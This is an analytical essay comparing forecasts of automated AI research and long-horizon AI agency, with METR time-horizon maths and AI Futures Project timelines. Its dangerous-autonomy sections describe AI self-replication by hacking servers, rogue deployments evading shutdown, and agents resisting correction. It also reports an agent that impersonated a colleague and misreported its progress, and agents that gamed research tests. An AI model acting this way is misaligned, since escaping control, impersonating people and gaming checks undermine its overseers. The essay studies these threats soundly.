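# Which arrives first, automated AI research or competent long-horizon agency?

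## The two capabilities and what counts as arriving

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that makes AI more capable. Long-horizon agency is the ability of an AI system to pursue an aim over days or longer in an open-ended setting, with little or no human help. Both are improving, and nobody knows which will mature first. The order matters because it affects how much people will understand, and how much help they will have, when the second capability arrives. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed the danger that automating AI research would leave people with less understanding and control of it, and less time to react to its results. That is a reason to hope that systems able to act alone for weeks do not arrive while research is being automated.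 But AI companies also count on automated research to keep such systems safe. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to hand more of their safety work to AI as it improves. Those plans depend on AI becoming good at research before it could act effectively against its developers.

### Automated research as a ladder

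Toner and colleagues divide AI research into scientists' work and engineers' work. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Engineers write the code for the experiments, keep them running, fix bugs and assemble data. AI was first used mainly for engineers' tasks, and the stages of automation run roughly from those tasks to the scientists'.

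At the lowest level, AI helps with coding by drafting a function or finding a bug, and a person decides what happens next. At the next level, people delegate whole tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

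Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure how far the company has automated its own AI research. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human intervention. At AL4, people give high-level instructions and supervise while AI does most of the work. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research in this sense and ran none of it fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

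The next two milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI that the leading AI company would give up its human programmers to keep, if it had to choose between them and AI help with coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have research taste, meaning skill at choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put SAR at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, and they expect it in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also limits the AC to 5% of the company's computing power and the SAR's research taste to 1%. These limits matter because a system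 that needed all the company's chips to do research would leave none for running experiments.

AC and SAR both compare AI alone with people alone. A company could pass either test and still slow down considerably without its people, because people and AI together may do much better than AI alone. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) accounts for this in its test for the final stage, full automation. AI research is fully automated if the leading AI company's progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% after it dismissed all its technical staff.

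Cotra admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and places it among three others. At *adequacy*, AI can make at least slow progress without any people. At *parity*, losing the AI would hurt progress more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, research would go faster without the people. Full automation in her sense is slightly above parity, and AC is close to a parity test for coding alone. In April 2026 she thought that research at a laboratory staffed only by AI agents would probably stop within weeks, though she would not have been very surprised to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. She writes that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

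The share of research done by AI does not settle how close the last rung is. Under *Amdahl's law*, the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* applies this to an imagined 200 research activities. If AI is superhuman at 190 of them and no help with the other ten, and those ten make up at least 1% of the work, then research can go at most 100 times faster. By the same reasoning, an AI that did 90% of the work instantly would speed research up at most tenfold. That would be an enormous change, but if only people can do the remaining tenth, and research can't proceed without it, then dismissing them would stop research altogether and the AI would fail Cotra's test as badly as possible.

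Anthropic has adopted a threshold based on the speed of progress, which does not require AI to be able to replace any researchers. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra judged in November that Anthropic had already crossed it. This speed-up differs from *labour uplift*, which is how many times faster researchers effectively work with AI help. Experiments take computing power as well as labour, so a researcher who works twice as fast does not get results twice as fast.

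None of these milestones amounts to a runaway process. *Recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI that builds better AI, could speed up with each round or run into limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats "AI will soon fully automate AI research" and "progress will then accelerate until superintelligence" as separate claims. In November 2026 he became much more confident in the first but only moderately more confident in the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress.

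Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) lies beyond the ladder and is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In the AI Futures Project's working definition, TED-AI could automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Many of those jobs consist of looking after something for months. Both capabilities will therefore have arrived by the time TED-AI exists, whichever came first.

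### Long-horizon agency and its parts

A task can be long without demanding much agency. An AI system might make a million simple, unrelated decisions, or turn a job of twenty operations into eighty by making repeated mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore ignores the step count and defines a task as long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on retaining state (what has happened so far), keeping track of what depends on what, or recovering from errors across repeated interactions.

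They describe a run in a simulated software company in which these parts were missing. An AI agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Its plan was bad from the start, its record of what it had done was wrong, and it never checked whether its message had reached the right person.

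Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of this general kind. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. The study included only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail, but it suggests that noticing and repairing mistakes is a separate skill from carrying out each step.

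The remaining part is acting without fast feedback. A programmer finds out within seconds that code has failed its tests, but a shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock finds out weeks later and may never know which decision was at fault. AI does better on *checkable tasks*, which are more like the programmer's because a program can score their results quickly and automatically. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

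### Dangerous autonomy

An AI system could run a business for a year while doing exactly what its owner wants. *Dangerous autonomy* is a different ability, that of gaining resources, continuing to run and pursuing aims against the wishes of the people responsible for the system. It causes harm only if the system is also willing to use it and has the opportunity.

Willingness could come from unwanted goals. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought that such goals might emerge by accident in training, or that malicious people might cultivate them on purpose. Opportunity depends on access and supervision. A laboratory that lets AI agents run more of its research with less human review therefore gives them more opportunity, even if they would be bad at long-horizon tasks such as running a shop.

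An upper bound on the ability required is a fully self-sufficient AI population, which *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines as one that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. It would need power plants, chip factories and the robots to run them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra calls this a pretty late milestone and expects weaker ones to matter more for policy, for example how many people a given population of AI systems would need to keep it going. Her milestones essay on Planned Obsolescence ends at a still later point, where AI systems could trivially take over the world "if they wanted to", a condition that is needed because ability doesn't determine what a system wants.

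Below that upper bound, dangerous autonomy may require a quite uneven set of skills. A system that can break into servers and copy itself onto them has some of those skills, even if it can't keep a shop in business.

### How a time horizon works

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used measure of both capabilities. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

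METR starts from a set of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. (Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.) It then runs an AI agent on every task several times and records the successes. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, with the probability of success on one axis and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the logarithm of task length on the other. One way to write the curve is

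p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and the fit supplies h and k. The number k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h the fraction is one half, so h is the time horizon. Take an agent with h = 2 hours and k = 1. The curve gives it an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

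The *doubling time* is the number of months in which the horizon doubles. If the horizon is two hours today and the doubling time is four months, the horizon will be four hours in four months, eight hours in eight months and sixteen hours in a year. Reaching 167 hours, about a working month, takes between six and seven doublings, or a little over two years. With a doubling time of seven months, it would take nearly four years. The best public models have been getting too capable for the tests used to measure their horizons. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

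The horizon measures how demanding a task is for a person new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee would be quicker. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, as people often assume, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Combining short tasks does not make a longer one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

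The horizon estimates are also rough. In March, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and estimated that the resulting error was often a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The growth rate is less uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

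A bigger difficulty is that no particular horizon marks the arrival of either capability. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. For agency, METR (2026) pointed out in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved using a computer by sight, and that its tasks included no back-and-forth with a person. METR says it cannot tell from its tasks whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none.

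### One system, several answers

A hypothetical system does 90% of a laboratory's research under supervision. Researchers set its goals, read its results and step in when a project goes wrong. If the same system ran a small shop, it would fail within a month because it would lose track of deliveries and pay one supplier twice.

If the measure is the share of research the system does, automated research has arrived and agency has not. Under Cotra's test, the answer depends on the last tenth of the research. If that tenth includes deciding what to study, the laboratory stalls without its staff and neither capability has arrived. If the system also has a time horizon of 200 hours on software tasks, someone who defines long-horizon agency as a horizon of one working month, and automated research by Cotra's test, will conclude that agency came first. All three conclusions are about the same system,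 and none of them establishes whether it could copy itself to a server outside the laboratory, or would try to.

With the endpoints fixed, the possible orders are these:

1. Automated research comes first. AI systems can carry AI research forward without people while they still fail at open-ended work that lasts for weeks.
2. Long-horizon agency comes first. AI systems can run a business or a long project unaided while AI research still needs its human researchers.
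3. The two arrive nearly together, with too short a gap for people to make use of it.
4. Dangerous autonomy comes before either is complete. A system can gain resources and resist correction while it is still an uneven researcher and a bad shopkeeper.

The fourth can combine with any of the others, since it leaves open which of the two capabilities matures first afterwards.

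## Arguments for each order

### Research first: the checkability argument

The case for automated research arriving first starts from how companies train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The method needs a great many attempts and a trustworthy score for each. An experiment on a small AI model supplies both. It ends in a number, and if it goes badly the engineers can restore the starting files and try again, or run a thousand copies side by side. Nobody can rewind a shop to the first of the month. The argument built on this difference runs as follows:

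1. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a system can attempt many times and a program can score quickly.
2. Much of AI research consists of such tasks.
3. AI companies have more data about this work than about any other job, and a stronger motive to automate it.
4. Human researchers can supply what the systems lack, chiefly a sense of which questions matter.
5. AI will therefore take over AI research before it can manage open-ended projects that last for weeks.

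Daniel Paleka defends most of this in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). In his view, every company that seriously wants to win the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and works on other abilities mainly to raise or earn money. Companies can record what their own researchers type and train models to imitate it. Researchers also spend much of their day on tasks that are easy to turn into scored exercises, such as writing code from instructions, checking it for bugs and monitoring experiments. Paleka expects AI research to be automated steadily, while teachers and novelists will see little change for some time and then a great deal at once.

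Toner and colleagues say AI companies might fully automate their own research and still struggle to make the resulting systems useful elsewhere, because they can collect data on AI research much more easily than on other kinds of work.

Alignment researchers at Anthropic set AI agents to work on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem whose results can be scored. They concluded that automated research on such problems is already practical. But the agents also found unexpected ways to score well without doing what the researchers wanted. The researchers now see the main difficulty as designing tests that agents can't exploit, so whether a problem can be checked depends partly on the tests people build.

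Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is only about automated research, so it could come true even if long-horizon agency arrived first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) is more guarded, saying that such self-improvement has not been achieved and is not inevitable.

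The premise about human direction is weak. According to *6/4* (2026), a newsletter's account of Anthropic's essay, models are still worse than people at deciding which problems to pursue, but people could concentrate on those decisions while AI does the rest. Research would then go much faster. Yet a laboratory that relied on its people for direction would still fail Cotra's test for full automation. With this premise, the argument supports an early arrival of fast research but leaves open whether research without people would also arrive early.

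To automate research fully, models would also have to learn research taste. Paleka thinks companies will try to teach it by applying reinforcement learning to the whole process from idea to result. He recognizes that this is hard because good results are rare and come long after the idea. This training would therefore lack the quick feedback that made research look easy to automate.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this objection, arguing that an agent can improve a score step by step but can't choose its hypotheses that way, or decide what evidence would settle a question. Their agents did all the engineering on two open-ended research questions but made no substantial progress towards answering either. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect rapid gains on scorable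 problems, such as making AI systems more efficient, but don't expect those gains alone to produce broad self-improvement. They call the findings tentative. The study covered only two research questions, and the team had not yet tested newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

### Agency first, or at least required

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues for nearly the opposite order:

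1. Replacing a researcher outright takes the ability to carry a complex project through over a long time, to work with other people and to operate many kinds of software.
2. Many ordinary jobs demand less of these abilities.
3. AI will therefore automate a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research.

If those ordinary jobs include long, open-ended ones, then long-horizon agency comes first. If research needs agency, full automation of research can't come before agency, but both could arrive at the same time. For agency to come first, research must also require something that a well-run office project doesn't, and research taste is the obvious candidate.

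Epoch AI drew partly on a survey of what scientists do. Of 14 tasks listed for medical scientists, it judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, and for only one of the five most important. This is weak evidence about AI research, because medical scientists handle toxic materials and prepare tissue samples, whereas AI researchers run their experiments on computers. The claim about long projects applies better to AI research, and the test by Kirgis and colleagues gives it some support. Their agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also left more than half of one budget unspent and ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore. These failures show a lack of agency at least as much as a lack of scientific imagination. Kapoor and Narayanan, who were part of the team, report that some of their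 co-authors thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had settled on an early conclusion and could not use feedback.

Epoch AI also disputes the motive for automating research first. It estimates that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, and that the country spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. It therefore argues that AI companies would earn more by automating ordinary office work. Paleka gives more weight to the race between companies. He thinks they will put off developing abilities unrelated to research for as long as faster research helps them build their next models sooner.

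Feedback from research can also be as slow as feedback from running a shop. Thane Ruthenis made this point in a discussion under Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. A technique that improves a small model often fails in a large one, and trying it at full scale can waste millions of dollars, so nobody can give a model a million such trials to learn from.

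The best reply is that AI may not have to do research the way people do. A system with mediocre judgment that works quickly, cheaply and without sleep might make up for bad choices by trying more options. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued that most of the labour in AI research is engineering. Most of the people with relevant experience he talked to thought fast execution mattered about as much as taste, or more.

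### The LessWrong exchange of 2025

Steve Newman, who later helped write the report on the workshop, described a slow and a fast path to AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the slow path, AI excels at neatly bounded problems, but agents keep disappointing and AI only doubles the speed of the people looking for breakthroughs. The fast path is an example of the research-first order with a short gap. For a time, AI is superhuman at bounded mathematics and coding but still can't set a research agenda. It lets laboratories run so many experiments, however, that people stumble on what is missing.

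Greenblatt thought that scaling up existing methods could plausibly have the same effect as making a company's researchers work ten times faster. Ruthenis expected an effect equivalent to twice as fast at most. He argued that if engineering held research back, rich AI companies would already have hired more engineers. He thought the real limits were computing power and the judgment of senior researchers. Another participant gave the example of researchers who spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time, so output rises by about 80%. Greenblatt agreed, but added that people who worked so fast would rearrange their work to spend less time waiting.

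The dispute then turned to agency. Ruthenis thought AI had hardly improved at innovation, reliability, unfamiliar problems, or making good use of extra time. He suspected that all four weaknesses arise because a model finds the stored solution that best fits a problem and fills in the details, whereas a person can build a new picture of the problem and keep correcting it. In his view, more training would give the model more solutions to draw on, but it would still go wrong whenever a project needed one it didn't have.

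Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that reliability and the use of extra time depend on "agency skills", such as planning and noticing that one is stuck, and he saw no reason why training could not teach them. A lack of these skills might also explain the lack of innovation, since new ideas take long stretches of independent work. He also argued that if each generation of models comes closer to human level without reaching it, people who look only for human-level results will miss the progress until models reach that level.

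Ruthenis's list includes the claim that no innovation had ever come from a language model, which is now out of date. AlphaEvolve, which appeared later in 2025, searches for better algorithms by having a language model propose them, and Kirgis and colleagues list its improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. However, a program could score every proposal. Ruthenis had said in advance that success in mathematics would not convince him, because a model could learn to generate candidate proofs and discard the bad ones without any of the strategic thinking that open-ended work demands.

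Longer time horizons don't settle the question either. Another sceptic on the forum said that year that models might well pass METR's eight-hour tests, but still expected them to fail at a software engineer's day of work. Ruthenis similarly thought that AI would keep improving on every tidy test but disappoint in practice. He accepted that he would be wrong if AI agents replaced large numbers of experienced software engineers, and noted that each year without this would support his view only slightly.

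Kokotajlo and Ruthenis found tests that both took seriously. Ruthenis would be impressed by a system that solved harder and harder research problems the longer it thought, gained more from thinking longer than from running more copies, and needed hardly any extra human attention. Kokotajlo proposed giving an AI system his notes on a safety research project, talking to it for 20 minutes a day, and getting back finished experiments with a report. Ruthenis guessed that systems would pass both tests at about the same time, though he worried that a system could pass Kokotajlo's test using well-rehearsed routines.

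### Dangerous autonomy first: the lower-bar argument

A system that escapes from its owners doesn't have to be a good employee. The argument that dangerous autonomy comes first has three premises:

1. To get out of its owners' control and keep running, a system mainly needs to break into computers, copy itself and avoid being noticed.
2. Those skills are easier to train than research taste, since a break-in either works or fails.
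3. Replacing a research staff, or running a business for months, takes a much wider range of skills, and a serious weakness in any of them can be enough to fail.

If all three are true, dangerous autonomy can arrive while AI is still an uneven researcher and a poor manager. An unreliable AI can also succeed at some harmful tasks by trying repeatedly. If each attempt to break into a server has a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a failed one may alert the defenders. Running a business requires more consistent performance, since a shop that paid the right supplier only 2% of the time would fail.

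A test by Palisade Research, described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, supports the first premise. AI agents hacked vulnerable machines, copied their own parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto them and started working copies that could continue the attack. Vermes reports a related worry from METR in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. METR expects rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without their developers' permission, to become substantially more robust within months, though it does not rank the capabilities.

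The trouble with the argument is that, to "keep running", a copy on a stolen server must complete an open-ended task lasting weeks, against opponents and with nobody to help. It must survive after the server's owner fixes the security hole, find new machines, perhaps earn money to rent them, and repair its own mistakes. METR's priorities fit this reply. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of a METR report, METR gave a separate test threshold for replication low priority and put adaptation and general autonomy first. But according to the same summary, METR also thinks the authorities probably could not shut down well-hidden groups of rogue systems. If so, a system would need great skill only until it was well hidden.

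A first escape is therefore probably easier than either of the other capabilities, but lasting independence may not be. Experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting on its own. Criminal use requires even less capability from the AI, because the criminal can supply the aim and the long-range planning, much as a human researcher supplies direction in the laboratory.

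### Nearly together

One argument for a short gap is that research and long-horizon agency have a common cause. If good research and good management both depend on noticing that a plan has failed and forming a better one, training that produces this ability will produce both. Ruthenis and Kokotajlo, who disagreed about nearly everything else, came close to agreeing on this. Ruthenis wrote that an AI system able to improve the quality of research ideas, or reliably pick out the best, would make all human intellectual labour unnecessary. Kokotajlo thought that AI systems' lack of agency might explain their lack of innovation. They disagreed about whether current methods would produce these abilities.

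According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree about how to interpret AI's uneven progress. The central issue is whether agency is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15 years.

Uneven progress is also the main objection to the view that the two capabilities have a common cause. METR measured far shorter time horizons for using a computer by sight, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were competent at engineering but had poor research judgment. A defender can answer that these skills differ from the one in question and that the shared ability is still missing everywhere, but then the argument offers little basis for prediction until that ability appears.

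The other argument is that automated research can come first and will soon produce the missing agency. Greenblatt thought that full automation of research would probably need new components, but that faster progress might produce them quickly. At the workshop, an employee of a leading AI company told Toner and colleagues that he had used AI tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. If AI can build environments for practicing long projects, it can help train later models in agency.

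The length of the gap then depends on how much automation speeds up research. Suppose competent agency is two years away at the present pace of research. The wait would be less than three months if automation made research ten times faster, and a year if it only doubled the speed.

This calculation assumes that research is all that is missing. Toner and colleagues identify two conditions for that to be true. One is *sample efficiency*, the ability to learn a new task from little data. The other is avoiding slow trial and error, in which each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. Simulation may make that possible in some fields. But if simulation can't predict what customers will do next spring, a system learning to run a shop may have to wait until then to find out, however fast its designers work. Some participants in the workshop found it self-evident that AI good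 enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought that every new field would require costly data and adaptation, which would give governments time to respond.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Participants in the July 2025 CSET workshop fell into two broad groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI was still worse than people at some important things. Toner and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different views of how automation works.

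In one picture, AI does a growing fraction of the research and speeds it up tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, overcoming each obstacle along the way. In a second, automation grows in the same way, but each further improvement in AI takes more research than the last one made possible, so progress gradually stops. In a third, Amdahl's law limits progress to the pace of the activities that AI can't do. In the fourth, people keep discovering that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet handle. Research could then go very fast with people still at the centre of it.

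Each group can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. When AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics blamed a lack of general intelligence, while optimists blamed poor software that somebody would soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, optimists expect it to speed up the automation of the rest. Sceptics reply that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and score, so rapid progress only means that it will reach the next obstacle sooner. Nobody can tell whether there is another obstacle until it appears. Kapoor and Narayanan give the recent example of reinforcement learning, where people did not realise how much progress would depend on good environments until those environments proved useful.

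Toner and colleagues still want better data, including on messy tasks and on learning during a job. They suggest comparing how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people, as a sign of how far managers trust AI's research taste. They would also watch whether researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones.

Such data may be more useful for determining which capability will arrive first than for determining how far AI will go. Each argument about the order predicts a particular combination of success and failure, which people could observe before either capability is complete.

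| Argument | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | AI chooses and runs a laboratory's successful experiments for months without human direction, while the same systems still fail at long projects whose results no program can score. | AI does all the engineering, but research stalls whenever people stop choosing the questions. |
| Research requires agency | AI runs long, ordinary office projects unaided while laboratories still depend on their researchers. | A laboratory keeps up its pace without researchers, using systems that lose track of ordinary projects. |
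| Lower bar for dangerous autonomy | Copies of a system survive for weeks outside their owners' control, although the system still needs people for research and for ordinary projects. | Copies escape but soon fail because they can't adapt, pay for computers or repair their mistakes. |
| Common cause | Training in research taste also improves unrelated long projects, and the reverse, in the same generation of models. | One ability improves over several generations while the other barely moves. |
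| Research supplies agency | Agency improves suddenly after research speeds up, largely through training methods and environments that AI designed. | Research speeds up greatly, but agency still improves only as fast as real-world trials allow. |

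## Forecasts that date both capabilities

The arguments about order don't include dates. The AI Futures Project publishes dates for AC, SAR and TED-AI, which it calculates with a model whose settings anyone can change. Dates for dangerous autonomy, several of which Cotra has published, depend much more on personal judgment. Comparing two forecasts shows which milestone is expected first only if neither milestone includes the other.

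### How the AI Futures Model works

The model tracks *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If researchers find a method that produces an equally capable system with half the computing power, effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

As effective compute grows, AI does more of a laboratory's coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster. AI also gains research taste, so the laboratory learns more from each experiment. Both lead to better training methods, which raise effective compute again. But ideas also get harder to find, and faster coding helps less once researchers are mostly waiting for computing power. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

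The forecast date for AC originally depended on METR's time horizons. The forecasters extended the trend and guessed, very loosely, what horizon an AC would have. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether an AC would need a horizon of a hundred years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that by April he had lowered his median for the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

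They also had to guess whether each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If all later doublings also take four months, the horizon keeps growing but never becomes infinite. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, and if each takes 5% less, after 80 months. A few years of noisy data can hardly distinguish 5% from 10%, yet the choice moves that date by more than three years. The model applies the factor to effective compute instead of calendar time, but it is just as sensitive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that this one parameter can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. Its own simpler model doesn't separate coding from research taste.

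METR suggested that rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range, and in August the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred anchor. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, the part of it above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, d is the doubling time in months and t is the number of months from now. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂19, or about 21 months. Lifland and colleagues get May 2028 from this method.

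The starting value is in dispute. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. If the other two numbers stay the same, starting at 1.04 would delay the AC until spring 2030, and starting at 4 would bring it forward to autumn 2027.

The project's other new anchor is the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The forecasters guess what revenue a company with an AC would have. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors, which made him more confident. But he chose the numbers for all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have unconsciously favored their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before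 choosing their numbers.

For research taste, the forecasters estimate how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does. In August, their estimates were around four times as much. They also need to know how quickly AI will move from the median to the top of that range, and they originally inferred this from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. The SAR's date therefore depends partly on an analogy between research taste and quite different skills.

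Once AI replaces the researchers, progress may speed up or fade. In the December version, with Lifland's settings, improvements in taste alone usually weren't enough to cause a runaway process. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the last, although doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Extra computing power could still keep progress going. To estimate when TED-AI arrives, the model converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else, a step the project calls very rough.

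### The November update

The forecasts had been moving earlier all year. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and then to January 2030. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced a bigger change. They all now expected SAR in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

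The main reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving AI about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That is a much bigger effect than making researchers work 1.7 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, and that the AI Futures Model implies about eight times.

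The 1.7 is very uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI's share is still 80%, the speed-up due to AI could be from 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 as an estimate for May, so at the bottom of the range AI's contribution would not have grown since then.

They used several methods to get from the new estimate to a date for SAR:

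- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the parameters. This ignores any further acceleration from automation.
- Extending the labour uplift that employees report gives mid-2028. People may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but the uplift may also grow faster than the exponential curve that the method assumes.
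- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending the growth in uplift per point of general capability gives July or December 2027, depending on how much automation there was a year ago.
- A simple model by Tom Davidson gives some time in 2027, provided that better software alone can sustain a runaway process.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well gives a later date, because growth is then slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

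Several of these methods depend on what happened inside Anthropic over a few months, so the close agreement between their dates is less reassuring than if they had used separate evidence.

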